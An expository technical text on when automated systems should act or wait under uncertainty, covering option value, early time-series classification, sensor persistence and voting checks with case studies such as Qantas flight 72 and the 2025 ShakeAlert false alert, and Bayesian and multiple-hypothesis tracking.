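Wald's test treats the two possible decisions as equally final. Economists studying land use considered a case in which one choice keeps the other open. A planner who leaves a valley alone this year can still build there next year, but cannot restore the valley after building. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, also in 1974, analysed how this asymmetry should affect the decision. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument as a two-period model in which, at the start of the second period, the planner learns the future benefits of building.

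Suppose, with invented figures, that building will be worth either +40 or −60 in the second period, with equal probability, and that leaving the land alone is worth zero. The average for building is −10, so a planner who ignores the prospect of learning would build now if the first period's profit exceeded 10. A planner who waits will build only if the news is good, and can expect half of 40, or 20. Building now is therefore better only if the first period's profit exceeds 30, and the planner who ignores learning builds too soon whenever that profit is between 10 and 30. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, made this mistake by replacing uncertain benefits with their averages.

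The difference of 20 is the option value, or quasi-option value. In general it is

E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is what the planner can expect when choosing after the news, and the second is the best the planner can do when choosing before it. The first can never be smaller, so the option value is never negative. It is zero when no possible news would change the decision. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, likewise describes the chance to learn more as a necessary third element alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Waiting to see whether a blocked sensor will recover gains nothing if it cannot recover before the deadline.

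In the worked example, the extra reading reduces the expected loss from 30 to 7.2, so its option value is 22.8. The system should wait only if the delay adds no more than that to the loss. Here the delay adds 5, so the net gain from waiting is 17.8. Economists have used "option value" for both the gross and the net value. Fisher argues that the environmental version is formally equivalent to the one that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them: the environmental version measures the value of learning if a piece of land is preserved, and the Dixit-Pindyck version measures the net value of preserving it.

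### When the prospect of learning does not favour delay

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compares decisions that differ only in how much the decision-maker will learn before the next choice. The result for an all-or-nothing irreversible action, such as cutting a lander's engines or firing an airbag, is that if waiting is best with a certain amount of information to come, it is still best with more.

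When a commitment can be partial, Epstein finds that expecting more information can either reduce or increase how much one should commit now. A planner who can pave any fraction of the farmland should pave less now if more information is coming. A manufacturer who can order machines now, or later at a higher price, should order fewer now. In a model of household saving, however, better information about future returns gives the household a reason to save more, so that it has money to use the information, but also a reason to spend more today, because its prospects are better. Better information increases saving if the household's relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra spending loses its value, is below 1, and reduces saving if it is above 1. In the second case, the household makes a larger irreversible commitment, by spending more today, because it expects to learn more.

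In Epstein's last model, a firm must order machines before it gets news about prices, and it hires workers afterwards. If the firm expects more informative news, it should order fewer machines when workers can easily replace them and more when they cannot. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that the prospect of learning favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods. This exception fits Epstein's savings model.

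These exceptions concern the size of a first commitment, such as how hard to brake. The argument has a more basic limit for emergency systems, because doing nothing may also be irreversible. The planner can still decide about the valley next year, but an air-defence battery has no decision left to make once it is too late to launch at an incoming missile. Waiting therefore has option value only while the system can still act effectively, and any effectiveness lost during that time has to be counted against waiting.

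### Early classification of time series

Computer scientists have studied the timing problem with recorded data under the name early classification of time series. A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as the readings from an accelerometer. Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues (2026), in *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes*, write the loss from classifying a series at time t as

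loss = misclassification cost + delay cost at time t

The misclassification cost depends on both the predicted and the true class, so false alarms and misses can have different costs. The delay cost normally stays the same or rises with time.

Most methods have a classifier, which estimates the probability of each class, and a separate trigger, which determines when to stop. The simplest trigger stops as soon as the highest probability passes a learned threshold. Methods in the Economy family estimate the expected loss at every remaining step and stop when no later step has a lower expected loss than the current one. This avoids the error of considering only the next reading. Renault and colleagues say that the simple threshold is competitive on many datasets, but that methods which anticipate later readings consistently do better.

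Achenchabe and colleagues introduced a revocable regime, in which the software can change its decision until the time series ends but incurs a penalty for each change. They compared it with the older, irrevocable regime on 34 datasets with two classes each. The penalty for a wrong final label was 1, while the penalties for delay over the whole series and for each change ranged from 0.0001 to 1. The software could reconsider after every 5% of the series.

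Achenchabe and colleagues tested two methods that could revoke their first decision. Only 3% of first decisions could usefully be revoked when the delay cost was low, and 8% when it was moderate. Even so, the revocable methods had significantly lower losses over a wide range of costs. They lost this advantage when a change cost more than about 0.1, a tenth of the cost of a wrong label. The method that took the cost of changing into account before deciding was significantly better than the other for almost a third of the cost combinations.

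The result supports allowing corrections when the penalty for them is low, but the cost model suits labels better than physical actions. It penalizes a wrong final label, the delay until the last change, and the changes themselves. It has no separate penalty for harm done while an earlier, wrong label was in force, and the penalty for a change does not grow with time. It would therefore leave out a collision caused by an emergency stop that the software later reversed.

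Achenchabe and colleagues illustrate revocation with a car on a motorway at 120 km/h. The car brakes for a dark shape 300 metres ahead that has a 0.8% chance of being an obstacle, then releases the brakes when its shorter-range radars detect nothing. Under the simple rule for acting at once, braking at 0.8% makes sense only if a miss is at least 124 times as bad as braking needlessly. That is plausible for light braking on an empty road, but much less plausible with a lorry close behind.

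### Do the benchmarks resemble a sensor stream?

The 34 datasets came from a public collection in which every series is the same length and represents one complete event. A machine's sensor instead produces a continuous stream, most of which contains no event of interest. Wu, Der and Keogh (2021), in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, argue that this difference undermines most of the field's results. They doubt that any published method would work outside the laboratory.

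Spoken words illustrate three ways a data stream can mislead an early classifier. A system trained to recognise "cat" from its opening sound will also respond to "catalog", where the target is the beginning of a longer, harmless pattern. A system trained to recognise "point" will also respond to "appointment", which contains it. "Flour" and "flower" sound the same but have different meanings. The false touchdown signal on Mars Polar Lander was probably the same kind of problem.

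Wu and colleagues also found that many tests had used data that an early classifier would not yet have. The curators of the collection had rescaled each series to a standard average and spread, which requires the whole series. To measure the effect, the researchers took GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements in which actors either aim a gun or point a finger, and shifted each test series up or down by about as much as tilting the camera 1.9 degrees would. The accuracy of six early-classification algorithms fell from 87–95% to 59–71%.

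Rescaling is only part of the problem. In another test, Wu and colleagues placed the GunPoint movements between long stretches of random data and ran a method without the rescaling flaw. It produced thousands of false alarms for every correct detection. The ratio may differ for data from a real road or factory, but the test does include the long uneventful periods that the benchmark leaves out.

They suggest judging a method by whether it breaks even. In their example, foam in a distillation column costs $1,000 to clean up, but an engineer who is warned in time can prevent it for $200. They put the break-even point at one correct warning for every five false ones. By the rule for acting now, it should be one for every four, because a correct warning saves $800 and a false one wastes $200. The system should therefore warn when the probability of foam exceeds 20%. Both ratios allow far fewer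 than thousands of false warnings for each correct one.

Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021), in *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful*, reply that a well-designed system does not have to decide from an ambiguous beginning. If many words start with "cat", the software learns from its training data that the sound is weak evidence and waits for more. The benefit of deciding early also depends on how much harm a delay would do. Wu and colleagues had pointed out that classifying a half-second heartbeat when 64% complete would save only 0.18 seconds. Achenchabe and colleagues answer that the system should wait in that case because delay does very little harm, whereas half an hour's notice of a peak in electricity demand can be critical when power plants take time to start.

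The reply is right about the cost model, and it accepts part of the criticism by recommending that researchers drop rescaled datasets from comparisons. It is weaker on data streams. Software can learn that "cat" may be the start of a longer word only if its training data include words such as "catalog", and a benchmark with two tidy classes lacks them. Achenchabe and colleagues list data streams among the open problems. They also say that many real applications are confidential or still in development, so outsiders cannot check them.

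### When the costs change after training

More recent work has focused on the trigger. *Alert* (2025) trains it by reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its behaviour according to the penalties that follow from its decisions. Renault and colleagues then tested what happens when those penalties change after training, either because the balance between errors and delay shifts gradually or because the penalties vary randomly from case to case. They kept the classifier fixed and let the trigger keep learning. This made the methods more robust to such changes, and the triggers based on reinforcement learning performed consistently well across conditions.

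The experiments used synthetic data so that the researchers could control the costs. The experiments are therefore not the public, real-world test that Wu and colleagues had asked for. *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) also addresses changing conditions, but it still treats the first prediction as final.

A trigger that keeps learning needs feedback on the consequences of its decisions. Renault and colleagues note that some methods can learn only after the whole series has arrived, and only if the decision did not affect the rest of it. An irreversible action usually breaks the second condition. If a car brakes for a possible pedestrian, everything its sensors record afterwards depends partly on the braking, so the recording cannot show directly what would have happened if the car had waited. Methods that learn immediately from the consequences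 of each decision do not need the rest of the series, but somebody still has to assess those consequences, including for actions that turned out well.

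## Checking a signal by its persistence and by other sensors

Engineers usually settle the balance between acting and waiting in advance and build it into a fixed rule, rather than have the machine calculate an expected loss for each sensor reading. A persistence check requires a signal to last, or to recur, for a set time. Voting, written generally as k-of-n, requires a set number of sensors to agree, such as any two out of three. A plausibility check compares a reading with a prediction, which may come from a map, the laws of motion or the system's own estimate of its position, and rejects the reading if the two differ too much.

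| Check | What goes in | What passes | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Successive readings | A signal that lasts or recurs for the set time | A false signal that lasts long enough or returns at the wrong moment; a real event that is too brief or gives a patchy signal |
| Voting | Readings from several sensors | A signal that enough sensors report | One fault that affects several sensors; a real event that too few sensors can detect |
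| Plausibility | A reading and a prediction | A reading close to the prediction | A wrong prediction; a false reading that looks normal |

A persistence check is a crude substitute for Wald's test because it measures how long a signal lasts, not how strong the evidence is. Still, a trial of heart implants showed that a delay of a few seconds can make a large difference.

### Waiting before a shock

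An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors a patient's heartbeat and treats dangerously fast rhythms that begin in the heart's lower chambers, the ventricles. It can deliver a strong shock or a burst of weaker pulses called antitachycardia pacing. The heart can also race for other reasons, such as exercise, and doctors call a treatment inappropriate when one of these triggers the device.

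In the MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, Arthur Moss and colleagues studied 1,500 patients who had received an ICD as a precaution because they were at risk of a fatal heart rhythm. They randomly assigned each patient to one of three ways of programming the device. The conventional settings, described in the American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012), allowed treatment after as little as one second. The table shows how long a fast rhythm had to last before the device treated it.

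| Group | 170–199 beats per minute | 200–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

At 200 beats per minute, one second covers about three heartbeats and 12 seconds about 40.

Over an average of 1.4 years, both new settings greatly reduced inappropriate treatment. First inappropriate treatments occurred at 21% of the conventional group's rate in the high-rate group (hazard ratio 0.21, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.34) and at 24% in the delayed group (0.15 to 0.40). Fewer patients also died, with a hazard ratio for death of 0.45 in the high-rate group (0.24 to 0.85) and 0.56 in the delayed group (0.30 to 1.02). The second interval just includes 1, the value for no difference, so the trial gives good evidence that the higher threshold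 reduced deaths and weaker evidence that the longer delay did. Boston Scientific, which makes ICDs, funded the trial.

Treatments of real ventricular rhythms also became rarer, without an increase in adverse outcomes. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) suggests that many of the slower ventricular rhythms stop by themselves, but says the results need further study. In those cases, the device labelled the rhythm correctly but the treatment was unnecessary, so a record that showed only whether the label was right would count the treatment as a success.

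It is less clear why fewer patients died. The college's summary raises the possibility that pacing itself does harm. *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, a later analysis of the same patients, reports that those who had received an appropriate shock died at about six times the rate of others, and those who had received inappropriate treatment at about 2.6 times the rate. Patients whose only treatment was appropriate pacing had no detectable increase, although the interval, 0.36 to 2.88, is too wide to rule one out. A failing heart can cause both shocks and death, so these associations do not prove that shocks kill. The comparison between the trial's three groups is more reliable because settings were assigned at random, but it is based on only 71 deaths.

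Waiting can also withhold treatment from a patient who needs it. With the high-rate settings, the device would never treat a dangerous rhythm of 190 beats per minute, whereas the delayed settings would allow treatment after a minute. Even a faster rhythm can fail a persistence check if the signal is patchy. In ventricular fibrillation, the ventricles quiver instead of pumping, and their electrical signal can become so weak that the device misses beats and measures too low a rate.

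The trial was too small to measure a rare failure of this kind. Together, the two groups with new settings contributed about 1,400 patient-years. If untreated rhythms had killed one patient in 1,000 each year, they would have caused only one or two deaths.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped without a command from the pilots. The movement threw people without seat belts against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

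The flight computers had responded to a false angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the computers lower the nose to reduce it. Three separate units sent them the angle. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, explains that one unit had begun to send brief false values, or spikes, two minutes earlier. The unit had probably put the label of one measurement on the value of another.

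The computers compared the angles from the three units 25 times a second. If one angle differed too much from the middle value for more than a second, the computers rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. They normally calculated control commands from the average of units 1 and 2. If either reading jumped away from the middle value, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. After that, they took the next readings from units 1 and 2 without comparing them with unit 3.

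This design could handle a single spike or a lasting fault, but it failed when a second spike arrived just as the hold ended. Airbus reproduced the recorded movement of the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, by simulating the following sequence.

| Time from the first spike | Faulty unit | Angle used by the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Normal reading | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | Spike begins | 2.3°, held |
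| Less than 1 second | Spike ends, too soon for the computers to reject the unit | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 seconds | Second spike, 50.6° | 26° |
| About 1.6 seconds | Second spike ends | Falls gradually from 26° |

Another safeguard then prolonged the error. The computers normally limited how quickly the angle could change, to reduce the effect of sudden jumps, but they did not apply this limit to the first reading after a hold. The false value therefore took effect at once, and the limit then slowed the return to the correct value. A false reading that lasted about 0.4 seconds past the hold kept the nose-down command active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the pilots could not control the aircraft's pitch.

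Airbus had set the hold at 1.2 seconds because it considered this the longest time the aircraft could safely rely on an old value during a manoeuvre. The computers then needed a fresh reading, but they could have compared it with readings from the other two units before accepting it, which would have exposed the spike.

A longer persistence check protected the aircraft near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only if the high angle of attack lasted at least two seconds, and the computers would reject any unit that stayed wrong for more than one second. The other mechanism that pushed the nose down on flight 72 worked only at high speed, with the flaps and landing gear retracted. The ATSB concluded that repeated spikes could not have triggered a pitch-down close to the ground.

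Before the accident, Airbus had calculated that the probability of two units sending false angles at the same time was less than one in a billion per flight hour, but it had not identified the danger from repeated spikes in one unit. The flight was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate the ATSB judged to be within the certification limit for an event of this severity. Airbus later redesigned the filter.

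Airbus added the 1.2-second hold, among other changes to the filter, after a fault during a test flight of the related A340 in December 1991. The two sensors on one side of the aircraft were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected the correct sensor on the other side. The smaller A320 had no such hold, and the ATSB found that the 2008 spikes would not have affected it significantly.

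### Voting and shared faults

The 1991 test flight is an example of common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition makes several supposedly independent sensors wrong at the same time. Sensors mounted side by side on a fuselage can both give misleading readings when the aircraft slips sideways, and a majority vote then selects the wrong answer.

Suppose that each of three sensors gives a false trigger in one check out of 1,000. If the errors are independent, all three trigger falsely together with a probability of 0.001³, or once in a billion checks. Now suppose that a tenth of these false triggers come from a cause that affects all three sensors at once, such as a faulty power supply. This cause has a probability of 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, and the sensors' separate errors add almost nothing to it:

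0.0001 + 0.0009³ ≈ 0.0001

The sensors now fail together about once in 10,000 checks, 100,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. At ten checks a second, the time between false alarms falls from about three years to 17 minutes.

The voting rule also affects how often the system misses real events. In the next table, we assume that each sensor detects 99% of real events and that the sensors miss events independently.

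| Sensors that must agree | False alarms, independent faults | False alarms, a tenth of faults shared | Missed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 360 | 1 in 1 million |
| 2 of 3 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 34 |

Requiring all three sensors to agree, instead of two, makes false alarms about 3,000 times rarer if their faults are independent, but only about 2% rarer if they share faults. Either way, the system misses about 100 times as many real events. A designer who wrongly assumes independence could therefore accept far more misses for almost no reduction in false alarms.

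A fourth sensor of the same kind would not help much either, because the shared cause would usually affect it too. False alarms would stay near one in a billion only if no more than about one fault in a million were shared. Engineers can reduce the shared fraction by using sensors that work on different physical principles, with separate power supplies and communication lines. They can rarely measure the fraction precisely, because good sensors seldom fail together.

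The A330's designers had taken many of these precautions with the flight computers. They installed the computers in separate places and gave each one two channels that had separate processors and power supplies and checked each other's results. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but from the same specification, so both channels contained the flawed filter. During the first pitch-down the channels disagreed, but only because they had sampled the sensors at slightly different moments. The aircraft then transferred control of the elevators to another computer, which used the same filter and commanded a second, milder pitch-down less than three minutes after the first.

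### The earthquake that never happened

ShakeAlert is an earthquake warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates for California, Oregon and Washington. It relies on agreement between stations because a single station may respond to a passing lorry or construction work. One of its algorithms, EPIC, looks for the fast waves that arrive before the stronger shaking. According to ShakeAlert, EPIC requires triggers from at least four stations and from 40% of the stations nearby. *Implementation of a Machine Learning Classifier* gives the minimum data EPIC needs as one second from one station and half a second from three others.

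On the morning of 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, although no earthquake had occurred. USGS removed the event from its website moments later, but phones had already sounded alarms as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area.

USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), a preliminary account published in January, attributes the error to five stations near the California-Nevada border. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and ShakeAlert's processing centres. A fourth had a defective seismometer, and the fifth, in a town or city, responded to local noise. The five readings had only three separate causes, fewer than the minimum of four stations, but the voting rule counted the communications fault once for each of the three stations it affected.

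The origin of that fault is less certain. Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, reported that early findings pointed to a faulty power system at one Nevada station. Angie Lux, a scientist at the Berkeley Seismology Lab, told Graff that the malfunctioning station had disrupted data transmission and that ShakeAlert should have discarded the bad data. The later USGS account does not mention the power system. If both accounts are right, a fault at one station may have affected other stations' readings.

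Sparse coverage may have contributed. If EPIC raised the alert, five triggers could satisfy the 40% rule only if no more than 12 stations counted as nearby. In a denser network with more working stations, the five would have fallen below 40%. University of Nevada, Reno's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* (2026) describes a plan to extend ShakeAlert to the state and a request to Congress for funding in the 2028 financial year. New stations would make false triggers less likely to reach the threshold, provided that the stations did not all depend on the same communications link.

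People checked the data only after the warning had gone out. Jeff McGuire, ShakeAlert's chief scientist, said in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) that the system is fully automated, although staff are on watch around the clock. It is automated because there is so little time to act. ShakeAlert's automatic summary (2025) estimated that moderate shaking would reach Carson City about seven seconds after the message, and light shaking would reach Reno after about 12. Waiting even two more seconds for data would have used up a large part of Carson City's warning.

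The same delay would have taken away very little of distant users' warning time. At the speed implied by those estimates, shaking would have taken about a minute and a half to reach a phone 200 miles away. A system could therefore apply a quick rule near the supposed epicentre and a stricter one farther out. The stricter rule would not prevent every false alert, but it would allow time for the staff and readings from the other stations to show that an alert was false before it reached millions of people.

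ShakeAlert's record suggests that voting usually works. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by 'Something Out in the Field'* reported more than 170 real alerts since 2019, and Robert de Groot, who leads the operations team, called the Nevada alert the first that was false "through and through". However, this record covers only alerts that reached the public. SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) describes an evening in March 2026 when USGS's automatic detection system reported several California earthquakes, with magnitudes of 3.2 to 3.8, that had not happened. Phones did not sound an alarm for these; the MyShake app, for example, does so only for magnitudes of at least 4.5.

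A false trigger can even improve the result. When a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino, California, in December 2024, a spurious trigger from one station happened to keep the EPIC algorithm's location estimate accurate, which in turn kept its magnitude estimate accurate. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* reports this from a review of how the algorithms had performed.

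Another possible remedy is to check each station's signal before counting its vote. *Implementation of a Machine Learning Classifier* describes a version of EPIC that uses a trained classifier to reduce false triggers. This version has run in real time since April 2023. USGS says ShakeAlert already had safeguards against such signals, but that they were insufficient in this case. The agency plans to change how the software recognises false triggers while keeping alerts very rapid.

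### A correct reading that failed the check

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R Mission 1 spacecraft on the Moon in April 2023. The lander's computer estimated altitude from the craft's measured motion and compared the estimate with laser rangefinder readings. SpaceNews reported that the estimates and readings had agreed earlier in the descent.

The lander then passed over a crater rim, a cliff about 3 km high, and the measured altitude correctly rose sharply as the ground dropped away. The software, however, filtered out any altitude too far from its own estimate. It treated the difference as a sensor fault and, according to ispace (2023), blocked the sensor's altitude data from then on.

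The lander had slowed to less than one metre per second, as planned, when its estimated altitude reached zero, but it was actually about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and then, ispace believes, fell to the Moon. The cliff accounts for only about 3 km of the altitude error, and ispace did not explain the rest in its announcement. Drift may be part of the reason, since it is common in estimates based on motion alone.

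Mars Polar Lander most probably crashed because its computer cut the engines too soon. Hakuto-R's computer kept its engines running, but this could help only while the fuel lasted. Hakuto-R needed a correct altitude, and its filter had excluded the sensor that could provide it.

The filter had a legitimate purpose, since a broken rangefinder could also have caused a crash. But it treated every large difference as a sensor fault, when a sudden change in altitude can also mean a cliff. Later readings help distinguish the two. Once the lander is over level terrain, a working rangefinder shows it getting closer to the ground at a rate that roughly matches its measured speed, which a broken one is unlikely to do. The software could have kept testing the rangefinder this way instead of excluding it permanently.

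Better terrain data might also have prevented the error. ispace moved the landing site after completing a major design review in February 2021, and later found that its simulations had not adequately represented the terrain along the new route. The prediction was wrong, and engineers could have discovered this before launch by running the filter over a map of the actual approach.

### Signals meant to deceive

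These errors are all accidental, but a person who wants to cause a false alarm can choose a signal that fits the rule. Security researchers have shown that a picture projected onto a road, or shown briefly on a roadside screen, can make a driver-assistance camera detect a pedestrian or road sign that is not there. People in the car may not notice a picture that lasts a fraction of a second.

A persistence check blocks a deceptive picture, such as a pedestrian projected onto the road, only if the picture disappears before the required time is up. Lengthening the check makes deception harder but also delays braking for real pedestrians. A vote between two cameras adds little protection because both record the same picture. Lidar is more useful against a projected pedestrian because it would detect a flat road and no body. It is less useful against a picture of a road sign because a real sign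 is flat too. A map of known signs could help there, but checking against it would also flag a real temporary sign at a construction site as suspect.

Researchers have also tested software that checks a single camera image for signs of a fake, such as unnatural brightness, missing depth or an object in an unlikely place. This avoids the delay of waiting for more frames. But good results on a fixed set of fakes are only limited evidence of protection, because someone who knows which signs the software checks for can design a new fake without them.

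## Keeping a classification open to revision

Persistence checks and votes either accept a signal or reject it. Software can instead keep a probability for each class an object might belong to and update these probabilities as readings arrive. The machine can then act on the current probabilities without treating the most likely class as settled.

### A running probability for each class

A Bayesian filter updates the probabilities after each reading:

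P(class | all readings) = P(new reading | class) × P(class | earlier readings) / S

S is the sum of the same product over all classes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. *Object Recognition and Identification Using ESM Data* (2016) applies this formula to tracked targets. The first factor, the likelihood, is how probable the new reading would be if the object belonged to that class. If a classifier reports only a label, engineers can take the likelihoods from a table of its past errors. In MathWorks' *Introduction to Class Fusion and Classification-Aided Tracking*, for example, one classifier labels a truck as a truck 90% of the time, as a car 5%, as a bicycle 3% and as a pedestrian 2%.

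Suppose a pedestrian is crossing a dark road, and the software starts by giving pedestrian, bicycle and vehicle equal probabilities. The scores below are invented, and they can serve as likelihoods if the classifier saw the three classes equally often in training. Each group of figures gives the percentages for the three classes in that order.

| Frame | Scores in this frame | Top label in this frame | Accumulated probabilities |
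|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 / 15 / 45 | Vehicle | 40 / 15 / 45 |
| 2 | 40 / 45 / 15 | Bicycle | 54 / 23 / 23 |
| 3 | 50 / 30 / 20 | Pedestrian | 70 / 18 / 12 |
| 4 | 40 / 15 / 45 | Vehicle | 78 / 7 / 15 |
| 5 | 40 / 45 / 15 | Bicycle | 85 / 9 / 6 |

The top label changes in every frame, but the accumulated probability of a pedestrian rises steadily from 40% to 85%. A majority vote over the five labels would end in a tie between vehicle and bicycle. The filter gives pedestrian the highest probability because that class was never worse than a close second, while each of the other classes scored only 15% in two frames.

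*Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on video of wild animals, where a classifier's label for one animal often flickers between species. The tests used bursts of four frames, one second apart. On the AnimalTrack dataset, the classifier alone was right 45.2% of the time. A majority vote along each animal's track raised this to 48.8%, and combining the probabilities raised it to 51.4%. The best gains on two other datasets were about five and two percentage points. Almost half the labels on AnimalTrack were still wrong, since a filter can only combine the evidence in the classifier's outputs.

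### Labels that harden

Like Wald's test, the formula assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, so repeated errors make the filter overconfident. *Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking* (2020) avoids some of this overconfidence by running its classifier only when a sufficiently different reading arrives. However, it fixes the class once the probability is high enough, so the class can't be corrected later.

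Even without such a rule, a filter can become very slow to change. Ten frames that each favour "vehicle" over "pedestrian" by four to one produce odds of about a million to one. It would then take eleven equally strong frames favouring "pedestrian" before that class became more probable. If the software caps every probability at 99%, four frames are enough. The cap has to be higher than the probability the system requires before acting, or the system will never act.

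*Extended target tracking utilizing machine-learning software* (2023), which deals with animals, gives new readings less and less weight the longer an animal stays in view, on the grounds that an animal seen for a long time is unlikely to change class. But the animal's label may have been wrong from the start, and giving later readings less weight makes that error harder to correct.

### Storing motion apart from the label

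An object's past positions stay valid when its label changes, as they did in Tempe, so software should attach them to the object rather than to the label. It should use the label only to predict where the object will go next.

*Integrated Gaussian Processes for Robust and Adaptive Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) keeps classifications open to revision by giving every track a separate motion prediction for each class, along with the probability of that class. When the probabilities change, weight shifts between predictions that already exist. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker*, which is working software, uses a simpler version of this approach. It runs a pedestrian model and a bicycle model side by side, so a track continues when its label switches between the two, and it does the same for cars and larger vehicles.

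Autoware's default table of permitted matches limits this protection. A new detection can join a track only if both belong to the same group. Cars, trucks, buses and trailers form one group, and pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles form another. A detection classified as "unknown" can join only an "unknown" track. With these settings, an object whose classification changed from vehicle to bicycle, as in the Tempe crash, would probably start a new track without its earlier positions.

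A tracker can avoid this by treating the label as one clue among several when it matches detections to tracks. MathWorks simulated six aircraft-like targets in close formation, with a classifier that was right 85% of the time. Matching worked best with 70% of the weight on class and 30% on motion. Matching by class alone is risky because one wrong label can attach a detection to the wrong object.

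### Carrying rival explanations

Sometimes the software cannot tell which object a reading came from. If two people pass close together in the dark, for example, it may not be able to tell whether they crossed paths or both turned back. Multiple hypothesis tracking, which Donald Reid described in 1979, keeps both explanations and uses later readings to choose between them. Reid and two colleagues recount its history in the Journal of Advances in Information Fusion's *Special Issue on Multiple-Hypothesis Tracking* (2019). Much of the early interest came from naval surveillance, where sightings of ships were sparse and it was worth waiting for a more distinctive one.

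Each new detection may belong to an existing track, come from a new object or be a false alarm. A hypothesis is one consistent explanation of all the detections so far, and its probability depends on how well the detections fit it. The number of hypotheses grows very quickly. The lecture *Target Tracking Le 5* (Hendeby and Karlsson, 2019) includes a case where two tracks and three detections allow 30 explanations of a single scan. If every scan allowed as many, there would be 27,000 hypotheses after three scans.

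Finding the best explanation exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows. *m-best S-D assignment algorithm with application to multitarget tracking* (2017) cites unsatisfactory results for as few as ten targets and three scans in a crowded scene. Practical trackers therefore discard most hypotheses. Hendeby and Karlsson describe the usual rules:

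- Delete any hypothesis with a probability below a threshold, such as 0.1%.
- Keep only the most probable hypotheses that together make up, say, 99% of the total.
- Find the best current hypothesis, look back N scans, and delete every branch that had already split from it by then (N-scan pruning).
- Merge hypotheses that have the same number of objects in nearly the same places, and add their probabilities.

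The tracker can also treat groups of objects that are far apart as separate problems. *Scaling Data Association for Hypothesis-Oriented MHT* (2019) reports handling hundreds or thousands of hypotheses in real time with such methods. *Asynchronous Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion Over Sensor Track Hypotheses* (2026) keeps more hypotheses for harder groups, up to 3 + 5N² for a group whose best explanation has N tracks. The limit is therefore eight hypotheses for one track and 83 for four.

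Pruning unlikely hypotheses also commits the tracker to those that remain. *A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* (2015) reports that looking back three scans was close to optimal on a benchmark problem, but at ten scans a second the tracker would have to choose between hypotheses after 0.3 seconds. Pruning by probability can also delete a hypothesis that matters. If a miss is more than about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a hypothesis with a probability just under 0.1% can still justify action, but a 0.1% threshold would delete it. A safer tracker would keep an unlikely hypothesis until the commitment point if that hypothesis calls for a different action.

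### False objects that the tracker keeps alive

A tracker keeps predicting an object's position when the sensors briefly lose it, for example when a pedestrian walks behind a parked van. It does the same for a false object, such as one created by a reflection. This is riskier when tracks also help produce new detections, as they do in Autoware's *detection by tracker*, because the tracker may count its own output as new evidence. Such a detection cannot verify the object's label because it is partly based on that label.

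One remedy is to record where each detection came from and to let only new sensor data raise the probability that an object exists. Autoware's settings determine whether each input may start a new track and whether the tracker may trust that input's estimate that an object exists. Tracks have a default lifetime of one second, and Autoware's radar tracker requires three measurements before it reports an object. Like any persistence check, these limits also affect real objects. At ten measurements a second, the tracker reports a real object at least 0.2 seconds after first detecting it, and a short lifetime can cause it to delete the track of a pedestrian who is still behind a van.

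### Declining to choose a label

Software can also withhold a label until the evidence is good enough. C. K. Chow's 1970 reject rule sets that threshold. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for a loss of 1 for a wrong label and a loss of c for withholding one. The software should abstain when its highest class probability is at most 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the software in the five-frame example would abstain through frame 4, when the pedestrian's probability is 78%, and choose the label "pedestrian" at frame 5.

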